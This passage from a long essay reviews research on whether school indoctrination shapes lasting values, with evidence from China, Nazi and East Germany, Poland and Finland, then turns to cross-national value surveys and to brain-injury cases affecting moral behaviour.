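| Province with the new book from 2008 | 3.0 | 3.3 | +0.3 |
| Province that kept the old book | 3.1 | 3.2 | +0.1 |

The estimated effect of the book is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 points. Economists call this method *difference in differences*. It assumes that trust would have risen equally in both provinces if neither had changed its books. Nobody can observe that, but researchers can check whether opinion in the two provinces changed by similar amounts before the reform.

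A rise in school spending that began with the 2008 group could spoil the comparison, because only the pupils with the new book would benefit. An earthquake or a corruption scandal in the first province wouldn't necessarily spoil it, because both groups of pupils would live through it.

The rise or fall of a whole regime is harder to interpret. It changes newspapers, jobs and policing along with the schools, and the people who lived under the regime may have been unusual to begin with. Many researchers have treated the division of Germany into a communist East and a capitalist West as a natural experiment. Sascha Becker, Lukas Mergele and Ludger Woessmann dispute this in a paper quoted by Marginal Revolution (*Communism still matters liberty still matters*, 2020). They point out that the two regions differed before the Second World War, and that about a fifth of the East's population fled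 to the West before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961. People who hated communism were presumably among the most likely to leave, so those who stayed might have favoured it more than West Germans did, whatever the schools taught.

### China's politics textbooks

China's high-school curriculum reform comes close to the invented example. In 2001 the Ministry of Education declared that schooling should give pupils "a correct worldview, a correct view on life, and a correct value system". The new politics textbooks taught that the government's authority rests on the rule of law, that orderly political participation requires the leadership of the Communist Party, and that markets left to themselves cause waste and inequality. Four provinces introduced the books in 2004, and all the others except Shanghai had done so by 2010. In each province only pupils entering high school switched to the new books,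 and the college entrance exam changed along with the books.

For *Curriculum and Ideology* (2017), Cantoni, Chen and colleagues surveyed nearly 2,000 undergraduates at Peking University who had started high school between 2006 and 2009. Students who had used the new textbooks trusted officials more, thought bribery less necessary, saw China as more democratic and were more sceptical of free markets. These attitudes shifted by roughly 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations.

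In a VoxEU column on an earlier version of the study, the researchers estimated that the textbooks shifted students' views of how democratic China is by about 0.25 standard deviations. Having parents in the Communist Party made a difference of only 0.10. This doesn't show that textbooks matter more than parents, because many people join the party for their careers, and membership is weak evidence of what they tell their children.

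The government also wanted the reform to make students care about the environment and see ethnic minorities as part of one nation. But students' views of minorities and of their own national identity didn't reliably change, and their concern for the environment, if anything, fell. Cantoni and colleagues suggest that students may have seen environmental protection as an obstacle to economic growth, another of the government's goals.

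Richer provinces tended to adopt the new books first, so the rollout wasn't random, but allowing for income made little difference to the results. Attitudes also showed almost no trend before the switch, then jumped with the first group to use the new books.

Students don't seem to have just repeated what they had learned for the exam, since the questions didn't resemble exam questions and the answers varied widely. The most common rating of trust in local government was 3 out of 5 with both the old and new books, but the share of students who chose 4 was nearly 12 percentage points higher with the new ones. Trust in banks, foreign investors and people in general didn't change, so the new books hadn't just made students more inclined to give high ratings.

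A bigger worry is that only 18.6% of the university's undergraduates answered. The researchers later took a paper version round the dormitories and persuaded 347 students who hadn't answered online to fill it in. The effects among these students had the same direction as those in the online survey for 8 of 12 groups of questions. They were quite different for questions about whether ordinary people can judge their leaders, so the finding that the new books made students warier of unrestricted democracy is less secure than the others.

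Evidence on behaviour is mixed. Students who had used the new books were less likely to have bought shares or bonds, which fits their scepticism about markets. They were about as likely as other students to vote, join political groups or work with minority classmates. But many had never had a chance to vote, so the survey is weak evidence of how they will behave as citizens.

Some of the change may also have come from learning facts. The word "election" appears twice in the old books and 120 times in the new ones, and students who used the new books were more likely to know that China elects village heads. Someone who learns this may reasonably rate the country as more democratic without caring any more or less about democracy.

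### Children of Nazi Germany

Nazi schools taught racial hatred in every subject, and the Hitler Youth continued it after school. *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2015) examines whether this teaching had a lasting effect, using national surveys from 1996 and 2006. About 5,300 people in 264 towns and cities answered seven questions about Jews, such as whether Jews should have equal rights. The researchers counted people as committed antisemites if their answers to three of the questions were extreme, including whether Jews were partly to blame for their own persecution.

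About 4% of all respondents met this standard, but about 10% of those born in the 1930s did, more than double the share among people born in the decade before or after. A steady effect of ageing can't explain this peak.

The peak among people born in the 1930s is odd, since people born in the 1920s spent more years in Nazi schools. Someone born in 1939 was only six when the war ended. People born in the 1920s did have more negative views of Jews on average, and the women among them were more often committed antisemites, but the men were not. Voigtländer and Voth think many of the most fanatical young men had volunteered for the Waffen-SS and died. As evidence, they show that fewer men born in the 1920s survived in places with more antisemitic activity. Their explanation is plausible, but people born in the 1930s also went through bombing, flight and occupation as children, which may have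 affected their views too.

Nazi rule had more effect where prejudice was already common. Between 1890 and 1912, parties whose programme was exclusively antisemitic won over 40% of the vote in some districts and almost none in others. Voigtländer and Voth's estimates imply that where these parties had won 10 percentage points more of the vote, the share of committed antisemites would be about 4.4 points higher among people born in the 1930s, but only about 0.4 points higher among everyone else.

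The researchers explain this by *confirmation bias*, the tendency to accept what fits one's existing beliefs. Parents in these towns were probably also more antisemitic, so they may have repeated at home what the school taught. In places with little earlier prejudice, some parents may have contradicted it.

Voigtländer and Voth believe that schooling mattered more than films or broadcasts, because the number of cinema seats and radios in a town didn't predict how much its children were affected. But school and the Hitler Youth were compulsory everywhere, so no group of children had one without the other. The study is strong evidence that growing up under the Nazis had a lasting effect, but weaker evidence about how much of that effect came from lessons. The surveys also took place at least 50 years after the regime fell, so they can't show how many children believed what they heard at the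 time and later changed their minds.

### East German men and women

In East Germany, people born between 1945 and 1971 spent about twelve years in communist schools. Those born in 1971 had just finished when the Berlin Wall fell in 1989. Those born in 1972 missed about a year of communist schooling, those born in 1973 missed two, and so on. In *The Gendered Persistence of Authoritarian Indoctrination*, Elsayed, Hilbig and colleagues (2025) checked whether the trend in opinions across birth years changed after 1971. For example, if support for capitalism rose by 1 percentage point with each birth year before 1971 and by 5 points with each year after it, the extra 4 points would be the effect of one less year of communist schooling.

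The researchers first used a survey of about 5,000 East Germans from 1989 and 1990, before reunification. Each additional year of school made both men and women less favourable to capitalism and more opposed to joining West Germany, with effects of up to 6.7 percentage points. Western schooling can't explain the difference, because the younger respondents hadn't yet had any. However, people born in 1971 were turning 18 and leaving school, and a bend in the trend at that age could also come from starting work or becoming an adult.

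In surveys from 2016 to 2019, the effect appeared only in men. Men with more communist schooling were less satisfied with the market economy, less likely to call East Germany a dictatorship, and more likely to support the far-right party Alternative für Deutschland. For women, the estimates were five to ten times smaller and close to zero. The researchers found no change in the trend at 1971 among West Germans, so the result is less likely to come from something that affected all Germans of that age.

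Elsayed and colleagues considered several reasons why men's and women's views might have diverged. Income and employment are unlikely causes, because more communist schooling hadn't affected either one later in life for men or women. Military service is also unlikely, because men and women had held similar views just before reunification. The researchers think women may have adapted more readily to the new society, and they note that younger East German women increasingly outperformed men in school after 1990. This is weak evidence, since doing well at school is different from changing one's politics. If the divergence is real, early lessons can fade in one group and last in another even when both absorbed them equally well.

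### Poland and Finland

Studies in Poland and Finland followed pupils' careers and provide less evidence about their beliefs. In 1954, after Stalin's death, the Polish government removed much of the communist ideology from lessons. The change affected every subject, including mathematics and music, according to an LSE blog post (2024). *Long-lasting effects of indoctrination in school* (Costa-Font, García Hombrados and Nicińska, 2024) compared people born on either side of the school-entry cut-off dates, who had therefore spent different amounts of time under the new system.

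According to an article from DELab, a research centre at the University of Warsaw, a year in the new system, rather than the old one, raised people's chances of finishing secondary school by 1.15 percentage points and of completing higher education by 1.42 points. It also made them 1.69 points more likely to be working or looking for work nearly 50 years later.

Pupils may have learned more when teachers spent less time on ideology, or the old lessons may have made ambition seem less respectable. Only the second explanation involves values, and data on schooling and work can't show whether it is right. An earlier version, *Long-Lasting Effects of Communist Indoctrination in School* (2020), also reports that the school reform after communism fell had negligible effects in Poland, unlike in East Germany. That would make sense if Polish schools had little indoctrination left to remove.

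In Finland, psychologists from the University of Tampere designed a Marxist-leaning school experiment for the municipality of Pirkkala. It began in 1973 and was planned to last five years, but a public outcry ended it after two. The economists Jaakko Meriläinen and Matti Mitrunen traced two cohorts of pupils who had studied Marxist history in fifth grade. As adults, they earned about 10% less than a comparison group, and more of them worked in teaching, care and similar jobs. A follow-up survey suggested they were less satisfied with their work and more critical of the market economy.

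In *Taloustieteilijät arvioivat marxilaisen koulukokeilun vaikutuksia* ("Economists assess the effects of a Marxist school experiment"), the Finnish researcher Rantala (2025) doubts that a few hours of history a week could do this. The material was a smudged handout that pupils criticised. Meriläinen and Mitrunen think the teachers can't explain the result, because the municipality hadn't hired them specially. Rantala replies that ordinary class teachers who believed in the project could have brought its ideas about equality into every subject, and that young children often look up to their teachers.

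Rantala's explanation seems more likely, though nobody has data on the teachers' views. Either way, only one municipality took part, so anything else unusual about growing up in Pirkkala in those years could have affected the result. If the effect is real, it may be better evidence about values than the Chinese survey, because someone who chooses a lower-paid job that helps people gives up income to do it.

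### Lessons that pupils don't believe

Propaganda can also alienate people. After the First World War, some American states banned German from their schools to make the children of German immigrants more American. The economist Vasiliki Fouka found that the affected children were more likely to marry other German Americans and less likely to volunteer in the Second World War. In China, the political scientist Haifeng Huang found that crude propaganda lowered students' opinion of the government but made them less willing to protest, apparently because they took it as a sign of the state's power.

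Russia may be producing a similar mixture. Since September 2022, its schools have held a weekly lesson called "Conversations about Important Things", which promotes patriotism and the official view of the war in Ukraine. Journalists have described pupils who skip it or look at their phones, and teachers who quietly use the time for something else. The documentary *Mr Nobody Against Putin* (2025), which a school's videographer filmed, shows teachers reading from official scripts to children who often look bored.

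These reports are much weaker evidence than the studies of China and Germany. Teachers and parents who talk to independent journalists are probably more critical than most, and nobody has compared similar children with and without the lessons. Surveys are of limited help because criticising the war can lead to prison. A bored ten-year-old may also absorb more than he seems to, such as the idea that everyone around him accepts the war.

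Cynicism needn't weaken a regime either. The anthropologist Alexei Yurchak described how young people in the late Soviet Union voted for resolutions at youth meetings without listening to them. They had learned what to say in public. Most of them assumed the system would last forever, yet many found they weren't surprised when it collapsed.

Pupils' experience may determine whether propaganda persuades them or turns them against its message. Marginal Revolution also quotes a study by Christine Laudenbach, Ulrike Malmendier and Alexandra Niessen-Ruenzi, which found that East Germans still invest less in the stock market than West Germans, but that the effect reversed among people who had suffered under communism, for example from pollution or religious oppression. Peking University students had grown up during rapid economic growth, which made it easier for them to believe a textbook that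 praised the government.

### How common are such efforts?

States of all kinds use schools to win support. For *Varieties of Indoctrination*, Neundorf, Nazrullaeva and colleagues asked 760 experts to rate how 160 countries have done so since 1945. The experts judged, among other things, how much the government controlled the curriculum and teachers, how much effort schools put into political education, and whether the content of that education was democratic or authoritarian.

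The researchers define indoctrination broadly, as any deliberate effort by a regime to raise citizens who support its principles. By this definition, democracies do it too when they teach children to vote, tolerate opponents and hold leaders to account. The researchers therefore treat indoctrination as a matter of degree. Their dataset records what governments attempt, so a high score doesn't mean that pupils believed what they were taught.

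In *Children of the State*, Lindskog and Carelli (2024) tested whether such attempts change what people think, using a different historical dataset on reforms in 15 European countries that made pupils stay at school longer. On average, the extra schooling made people less favourable to strong leaders and political obedience, but it had no such effect in authoritarian school systems. This comparison shows that ideological education can cancel the liberalising effect school usually has, but not that it increases support for autocratic leadership, which is the claim in the paper's subtitle. In a broader comparison of 29 countries, the link between education and liberal views was also weaker where teachers had to show loyalty to the regime's ideology, whatever the curriculum contained. That fits Rantala's suspicion about the teachers in Pirkkala.

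Wanting obedience is close to what Schwartz calls conformity, but most of these studies measure something narrower. Trust in officials depends on beliefs about how officials behave. Hostility to Jews and support for a market economy are attitudes. An East German who disliked capitalism because he thought it made people poor might have cared about the poor as much as a West German who thought it made them rich. None of these studies gave Schwartz's questionnaire to pupils taught before and after a reform. Researchers could come close to that comparison with existing data, because the European Social Survey records people's year of birth and their answers to the 21 portraits.

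### Moral education or indoctrination?

If schools can influence people's views for decades, it matters when they have a right to do so. The word "indoctrination" once meant teaching, and Neundorf and colleagues note that it became an insult only after the First World War. Philosophers of education have since proposed several ways to distinguish indoctrination from legitimate moral education.

Some people define indoctrination by its methods, such as drilling pupils, punishing doubt or hiding opposing evidence. But nobody can reason a two-year-old out of biting, and most people don't think parents who simply forbid it are indoctrinating. A clever teacher can also lead a class to a false conclusion through what looks like open discussion.

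Others judge indoctrination by the teacher's *intention*. In 1967 the philosopher John White argued that an indoctrinator wants pupils to believe something so firmly that nothing will shake it. This explains why a propaganda ministry is indoctrinating pupils even if its lessons are lively and friendly. But by this standard, a sincere teacher who was herself indoctrinated and wants only to pass on the truth does not seem to be indoctrinating anyone.

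A test by *outcome* depends on whether pupils end up holding the belief so firmly that reasons can't change their minds. This accounts for the harm to the pupil, but a teacher can't know the outcome in advance. A stubborn child may also become closed-minded after a lesson that left all his classmates thinking for themselves.

In *A Theory of Moral Education* (2018), the British philosopher Michael Hand defines indoctrination as teaching that leads people to hold beliefs on some basis other than relevant evidence and argument. Hand argues that if a moral standard has a sound justification, teachers can aim to convince pupils of it without indoctrinating them, by helping them understand that justification. Teachers should present the arguments and leave the question open when informed people reasonably disagree about a standard.

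Hand thinks that some standards pass this test, and his argument goes roughly as follows:

1. People live together, have roughly equal powers, care most about themselves and those close to them, and want more than there is to go round.
2. Conflict is therefore always a danger, and cooperation can easily break down.
3. Fear of punishment can't prevent this alone, because nobody can watch everyone all the time.
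4. So everyone has good reason to hold, and to want others to hold, standards against killing, stealing and lying, and in favour of fairness, keeping promises and helping people in need.

The argument doesn't depend on any religion or political system, which is a great advantage in a school with pupils from many backgrounds. It works best among people who can harm or help one another. A powerful majority might keep the peace among its own members while treating a small minority badly, and the argument gives that majority less reason to stop. It also barely applies to animals or people in distant countries, so it supports only part of what Schwartz calls universalism.

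Applying this in practice is also difficult, because someone has to judge which values are justified. Chinese officials, too, believed that they were teaching "correct" values. Hand can answer that a standard is justified only if the argument for it is sound, whoever believes it, but in most countries the government that wants the lesson taught will be the one judging the argument.

#### A duty to vote

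Suppose the education ministry of a democratic country wants more people to vote, so it tells schools to teach twelve-year-olds that every citizen has a moral duty to vote. Ruth, a teacher, explains the reasons, welcomes objections, and ends by telling the class that it is wrong to stay at home on election day.

Ruth's method seems acceptable, since she gives reasons and lets pupils argue. She would be pleased if a pupil found a good counterargument, while the ministry wants a habit that lasts for life. At thirty, one pupil votes because she still finds the reasons convincing, while another feels guilty whenever he misses an election and doesn't know why.

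Ruth's last sentence fails Hand's test. A single vote almost never decides an election, and the philosopher Jason Brennan has argued that people who know little about politics may do better not to vote. Others reply that democracy would fail if everyone reasoned this way, and that sharing the work is only fair. Informed people disagree, so Ruth should set out both sides and let her pupils decide. She can still teach them how elections work and how to register.

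Hand's test is the most useful of the four for planning a lesson, because a teacher can apply it beforehand. But it mainly determines what she may teach as true, and a school could still drill a justified standard into its pupils, so a good lesson also has to pass the test of method. The Chinese textbooks' claim that political participation becomes disorderly without the Communist Party fails both tests, since informed people dispute it and pupils had to learn it for an exam that decided their future. The same books' advice to protect the environment is much easier to justify, but pupils studied it for the same exam.

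## Surveys of how far people and nations differ in values

In international surveys, most nations rank Schwartz's ten values in much the same order, despite their different schools, religions, laws and living standards. If these differences largely determined what people value, the rankings should vary widely. Nations disagree far more about religion, sex and obedience.

### The ranking most nations share

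Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, compared average ratings of values from 63 nations. The ratings came from schoolteachers in 56 nations, college students in 54, and roughly representative samples of adults in 13 nations or regions within nations.

| Rank | Adults in 13 nations | Students in 54 nations | American students |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Benevolence | Benevolence | Benevolence |
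| 2 | Self-direction (tied) | Self-direction | Achievement |
| 3 | Universalism (tied) | Universalism | Hedonism |
| 4 | Security | Achievement | Self-direction |
| 5 | Conformity | Security | Conformity |
| 6 | Achievement | Conformity | Security |
| 7 | Hedonism | Hedonism | Universalism |
| 8 | Stimulation | Stimulation | Stimulation |
| 9 | Tradition | Tradition | Tradition |
| 10 | Power | Power | Power |

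Schwartz and Bardi measured agreement by correlating each nation's ratings of the ten values with the average of the other samples. The mean correlation was 0.92 among the 13 adult samples, with Chile lowest at 0.80. The mean was 0.90 for teachers and 0.91 for students.

Two groups' value rankings can correlate highly even when they differ widely on a particular value. American students ranked universalism seventh, while students worldwide ranked it third. The two rankings still correlate at about 0.75, partly because both groups ranked stimulation, tradition and power lowest.

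Schwartz and Bardi suggest that the order reflects what societies need. Families and other small groups fall apart unless their members help one another, so parents everywhere encourage benevolence. Societies also need people who work willingly and solve problems, which favours self-direction. The pursuit of power often harms others, so few societies encourage it. This explanation is plausible, but Schwartz and Bardi devised it after seeing the ranking. Döring and colleagues found a similar order among children aged 7 to 11, so the order doesn't depend on adult experiences such as having a job.

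People may also agree on which answers sound good, a worry that the small timed test of values also raised.

The main exceptions to the ranking were the samples of black Africans and the students in Fiji and the Philippines. These groups put conformity first and gave unusually little importance to self-direction. Schwartz and Bardi point out that the African households averaged more than ten people, often from several generations. Living so closely together requires many rules and leaves children little privacy to develop their own ideas.

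Careless answers wouldn't produce the same unusual ranking in country after country, but the African nations' ratings correlated above 0.9 with the average for the rest of their region. This makes poor measurement less likely as another explanation, although answers from a few of these samples didn't clearly separate all ten values.

Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, used three questionnaires to check how far people in different countries agree about values. These were Schwartz's survey of teachers and students in 67 countries, the portraits questionnaire in 19 European countries, and the World Values Survey in 62 countries. The last two had representative samples, and together the three covered about 169,000 people. Fischer and Schwartz found more agreement than disagreement, especially about values connected with autonomy, competence and close relationships.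 Only conformity looked like a value that compatriots share and that sets their country apart from others.

### How much of the difference lies between countries?

Average rankings don't show how much individuals differ, so researchers use the variance (the square of the standard deviation). They divide it into a part that comes from differences between national averages and a part that comes from differences among people in the same country.

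Suppose the variance in how much people care about security is 1, of which 0.1 lies between countries and 0.9 within them. If we pick two people at random, the average of the squared gap between their scores is twice the variance that separates them:

two compatriots: 2 × 0.9 = 1.8

two people from different countries: 2 × (0.9 + 0.1) = 2.0

The square roots are 1.34 and 1.41, so two people from different countries typically differ only about 5% more than two compatriots.

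Some pairs of countries are further apart than others. The standard deviation of the national averages in this example is √0.1, or about 0.32. If one country is 0.32 above the world average, another is 0.32 below it, and scores follow a bell curve, a random person from the first country will care more about security than a random person from the second about 68% of the time.

The countries differ much more at the extremes. About 3.8% of people in the first country would score above 2, against 0.7% in the second. So a modest difference in averages can give one country five times the share of people who care intensely about security, which could matter a great deal in politics.

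Measurement error makes the share between countries look too small. Careless answers add to the differences among individuals but mostly cancel out in a national average. If 0.1 of the measured variation were between countries and 0.9 within them, but 0.3 of that 0.9 were error, the true share between countries would be 0.1 ÷ 0.7, or 14%.

Published estimates of the share of variation in values that lies between countries range from about 2% to 36%. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel argued that national differences "dwarf" those within societies. Magun, Rudnev and Schmidt (2013) reply in *Within and Between-Country Value Diversity in Europe* that this isn't true of Schwartz's basic values in Europe, where the populations of different countries overlap a great deal in their values.

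The two sides were measuring different things. Inglehart and Welzel's work relies on questions about topics such as God, abortion and homosexuality, on which countries differ unusually widely. *Progressing Discourse From “How Much a Human’s Life is Cultural?”* (2025) compares 243 survey questions across up to 88 countries. National differences were large for religion, sexuality, trust and beliefs about outsiders, and smaller for economic values and the qualities people want in children. Saucier and colleagues (2015) had reached a similar conclusion with about 8,000 people, mostly students, in 30 countries. They found the widest gaps in religion, everyday norms, family roles and ethnic nationalism, not in the standard measures of values.

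### Are countries growing apart?

Between 1981 and 2022, the World Values Survey put the same 40 questions to people in 76 countries, though not every country took part each time. National averages moved apart on 27 of the 40. Many social scientists had expected trade, television and rising incomes to make values around the world more alike.

National averages diverged most clearly on questions about tolerance and obedience. Their standard deviation rose by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable, by 61% on euthanasia and by 42% on whether obedience is an important quality in a child. Between each country's first and latest surveys, the share of people who chose obedience as important fell from 39% to 18% in Australia and rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan.

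Rich Western countries account for much of the change, because they became more tolerant while averages across Asia and Africa stayed about the same. But wealth alone doesn't explain this pattern. Income per person roughly doubled in both Canada and Hong Kong between 2000 and 2020. On a scale from 0 to 1, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada, but only from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong. Countries in the same region have become more alike.

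Few countries took part in the earliest surveys, so the gaps could have widened just because more varied countries joined later. But values also moved apart between the 1990s and the 2000s among the 33 countries with data from the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s, though not reliably after that. The divergence therefore seems real, but it may have slowed.

The growing divergence between nations is also compatible with a shared ranking of values. Most of the questions with the widest new gaps ask whether a particular act is justifiable, so they measure attitudes rather than values. Two nations can both put benevolence first while disagreeing more and more about divorce. Obedience is different because it is part of conformity, the one value on which Fischer and Schwartz had found marked national differences.

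### What national averages hide

If half the people in a country rate tradition 6 and stimulation 2, and the other half do the reverse, the country averages 4 on both values, just like a country where everyone rates both 4. *A New Empirical Approach to Intercultural Comparisons of Value Preferences* (2020) therefore argues that national averages describe a fictitious person. It proposes matching each person to one of ten ideal rankings, such as the one Schwartz's circle predicts for someone who puts stimulation first, and counting how many people in each country fit each ranking.

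Magun and colleagues had done something similar with 61,299 people in 33 European countries, using a statistical program to sort them into six groups by their patterns of values. All six groups appeared in every country. On this view, Swedes and Ukrainians differ mainly because their countries have different proportions of each group. The largest group, with 38% of people, had the weakest preferences.

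In *Schwartz Value Clusters in Modern University Students* (2020), Maslova, Shlyakhta and Yanitskiy sorted 1,237 students in Russia and Ukraine into three groups by their values. One group, with 28% of the students, stood out for valuing power, achievement and hedonism. The other two stood out for valuing tradition, conformity, benevolence and universalism.

The researchers compared each rating with the average rating for the same value, so the result doesn't show that more than a quarter of the students cared most about power. A student in the first group cared more about power than other students did, but may still have cared more about kindness than power. The researchers also didn't correct for the habit of giving high or low ratings to everything, which may partly explain the difference between the other two groups. They acknowledge that the students' answers varied continuously, so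 any division into types is partly arbitrary.

Other critics think culture is found more in laws, customs and expectations than in individual ratings. Schwartz himself has described culture as something researchers can't observe directly and must infer from its effects. *Cultural and personal values interact to predict divorce* (2025) illustrates how surroundings can matter. People who valued self-direction, stimulation or hedonism were more likely to accept divorce and to get divorced. Personal values made more difference in countries that emphasise autonomy than in those that emphasise group ties and tradition.

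Two women in different kinds of country could both give self-direction a 6, even if one can leave an unhappy marriage fairly easily and the other would lose her children and her family's respect by leaving. Their identical ratings would add nothing to the variance between countries, although their cultures lead them to live very differently. A small share of variance between countries therefore shows that people state similar priorities, but it doesn't show that culture has little effect on their lives.

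### Moral rules in 60 societies

Questionnaires also miss most of the small societies that anthropologists have studied. *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) used anthropologists' written descriptions of 60 societies, chosen to represent the world's regions, to test the theory that morality consists of solutions to problems of cooperation. The theory predicts that people everywhere will approve of seven kinds of behaviour: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, respecting superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly and respecting property.

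The researchers collected 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms, and recorded whether each one presented any of the seven as morally good or bad. They found 962 such judgements, and 961 were favourable. The exception concerned the Chuuk of Micronesia, who, one anthropologist wrote, admired open theft because it showed the thief wasn't afraid of others. Seven other paragraphs described the Chuuk as approving of respect for property.

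| Behaviour | Societies with evidence of approval |
|---|---|
| Respecting property | 90% |
| Helping family | 78% |
| Helping one's group | 73% |
| Returning favours | 72% |
| Respecting superiors | 58% |
| Being brave | 53% |
| Dividing disputed goods fairly | 15% |

More than 15% of the societies may have valued fairness. The researchers counted only cases where sharing settled or prevented a dispute, and many texts praised sharing without mentioning one. They also tended to find more of the seven values in societies with more pages of description.

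The near-perfect score is less impressive than it looks because, under the coding rules, merely mentioning "family loyalty" or "property rights" counted as approval. Words such as "loyalty", "bravery" and "theft" already imply a judgement, so an anthropologist who uses them partly determines how the passage will be coded. The result still counts against the claim that some societies reject these rules outright, because anthropologists would probably have remarked on a society that despised bravery or family loyalty.

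In *Moral universals*, Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024) extended the work to 256 societies by using a computer to search the texts for words connected with each value. They again found most of the seven values in most societies. A computer can process far more text, but counting words can't show how strongly people hold a value or what they do when two values conflict.

Both methods also reveal little about how people treat outsiders. Under the coding rules, respect for property included not stealing "from your group at least". A society that forbids all theft and one that forbids robbing neighbours but celebrates raids on strangers would both count as approving of respect for property, although a stranger would be much safer in the first.

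Critics also doubt that cooperation covers all of morality. In a published comment on the study, the psychologist Paul Bloom pointed out that people everywhere care about sexual conduct and the treatment of the dead. Curry and colleagues reply that rules about corpses can protect others from disease, and they expect to find that many sexual rules serve cooperation too. This still has to be shown, but the evidence that the seven values are widespread doesn't depend on it.

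### Shared words and different demands

The main objection to this evidence of agreement is that people may endorse the same value in words but disagree about what it requires them to do. Respect for parents is a good test because few people anywhere would say they are against it.

The philosopher David Wong, another commentator on the study of 60 societies, mentions an old Chinese dispute about a father who steals a sheep. Confucius said the son should not report him. Xunzi, a later Confucian, taught that a son should follow what is right rather than his father when the two conflict.

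Suppose two brothers today disagree in the same way. On Schwartz's survey, both rate "honouring parents" and "honest" 6 out of 7. They may still rank the two values differently, so that one brother puts his father first when he has to choose. Or both may put honouring their father first but apply that value differently, with one thinking it means protecting him and the other thinking it means stopping him from living as a thief. In either case, their survey answers would be the same.

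The objection is partly right. National differences are largest on concrete questions, such as whether divorce is justifiable, and an abstract question about kindness or freedom would miss them. But differences in application don't always follow national borders. Confucius and Xunzi belonged to the same tradition, and in Brazil, India and Britain, people from the same country often had different situations in mind for the same value.

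A disagreement about a concrete case can also come from different circumstances. A mother in a poor village may want an obedient son because the family will go hungry if he neglects the animals, and because she will depend on him in old age. A mother in Melbourne may want an independent daughter because independence will help the daughter find good work. Both want their children to do well. Kohn gave a similar explanation of why American factory workers and professionals wanted different things for their children.

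Surveys are best at detecting differences in how people rank values, especially if they make people choose between them. They can detect some differences in how people apply values by describing a situation and asking what someone should do, though they also have to ask what people believe about the facts. Comparisons are less reliable when the questions don't work equally well across groups. Strack and Dobewall examined data from 33 countries after earlier researchers had concluded that Schwartz's circle fits "somewhat less well in less developed societies".

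Survey answers can't identify ultimate values, because they show how important something is to a person but not why. Three parents may all choose obedience as an important quality in a child. One thinks obedient children stay safe, another believes that God commands obedience, and the third thinks a child should obey even if no good comes of it. Only the third certainly values obedience for its own sake. Ratings may also mix what people want for themselves with what their culture tells them to want, which is why *What Kinds of Value Motives* treats personal and prescriptive values separately.

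An interviewer could ask the parents whether obedience would still matter if it did nothing for a child's safety and God had never commanded it. The first parent might immediately say no. The second might be unable to imagine a world without God's commands and could only guess how they would feel. Even the third might be wrong about their own reasons, since people often forget why they came to care about something.

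## Clinical cases: brain injury, psychopathy and pain that does not distress

Most people who know that an act is wrong also feel bad about doing it and try to avoid it. Because knowing, feeling and acting usually go together, surveys can't show which of them a value depends on. In some unusual patients, they do not occur together. Some people with brain injuries can explain a rule but still break it, and others say they feel pain but don't mind it.

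### Injuries in adulthood

The *ventromedial prefrontal cortex* is at the front of the brain, above the eye sockets and near the midline. *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex* (Schneider and Koenigs, 2017) describes a careful, responsible man known as EVR, who had damage to this area on both sides after surgeons removed a tumour when he was 35. He became too disorganised to keep a job, went bankrupt in an unwise business venture, and eventually had to move in with his parents after his marriage ended. Yet he did as well as other people, or better, on nearly every standard test of intelligence, language and attention.

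People with such injuries usually still know how one ought to behave, according to *A neuroanatomical and cognitive model of impaired social behaviour in frontotemporal dementia*. The neurologist Antonio Damasio thinks they have lost the bodily feelings that warn other people away from bad choices. In a card game that illustrates this idea, two decks pay $100 a card but cost $1,250 for every ten cards, a net loss of $250. The other two pay $50 a card but cost $250 for every ten, a net gain of $250. Healthy players start to sweat slightly before they reach for a losing deck, and gradually avoid those decks. Patients like EVR don't sweat beforehand and keep choosing them.

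The patients also have trouble with choices that involve neither risk nor morality. Some prefer A to B and B to C, but not A to C. In one experiment, patients kept choosing a food after eating their fill of it, much like the overtrained rats that press a lever for food they no longer want. The damage may therefore disturb how people judge what anything is worth to them at the moment. It's less clear how much the damage changes their feelings. Schneider and Koenigs cite some experiments in which patients felt less regret than other people, and others in which they felt just as much.

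Evidence is mixed on whether these patients also care less about others. In *Human ventromedial prefrontal cortex is necessary for prosocial motivation* (Lockwood, Cutler and colleagues, 2024), 25 of them squeezed a handle to earn money, sometimes for themselves and sometimes for a stranger. They earned about as much for themselves as healthy people and patients with damage elsewhere did, but about a quarter less for the stranger. However, *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?* (Scheffer, Reber and colleagues, 2026) found no sign that 13 such patients avoided empathy. When shown photographs of child refugees, they chose to write about the child's feelings rather than appearance 47% of the time, compared with 44% for patients with other injuries and 37% for healthy people.

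The two results are compatible, because thinking about a child's feelings takes much less effort than squeezing a handle. Thirteen patients are also too few to rule out a moderate difference. Lockwood and colleagues found that damage slightly further from the midline was associated with more generosity, so the patients' average combines opposite effects.

EVR's knowledge and reasoning resemble other people's, but his brain differs, and perhaps his felt experience does too. His case shows that knowing what matters isn't enough to make someone act on it. It is harder to say whether his values changed. He might still rate responsibility as very important on Schwartz's questionnaire, although it no longer guides what he does. Schwartz's definition requires a value both to be important to a person and to guide their actions, so it doesn't settle the question.

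A brain injury also does not determine what someone will do. *Certain Brain Injuries May Be Linked to Violent Crime* (Filley, 2026) describes 17 people with no criminal record who committed crimes such as murder and assault after brain damage. The damage most often affected a bundle of fibres connecting the prefrontal cortex to the amygdala, which is involved in emotion. But many people with damage to those fibres never commit a violent crime.

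### Injuries in early childhood

EVR had decades to learn right from wrong before his injury. In 1999, neurologists at the University of Iowa described two young adults who had been injured as babies, before they could learn it. One was a woman of 20 who had been run over by a vehicle at 15 months. She seemed to recover within days, but by age three she hardly responded to scolding or punishment. As a teenager she stole from her family, lied constantly and attacked people. The other, a man of 23, had lost part of his right frontal lobe at three months, when surgeons removed a tumour. He also stole, lied and threatened people, and neither showed guilt. Both had normal intelligence and came from stable homes with well-adjusted siblings.

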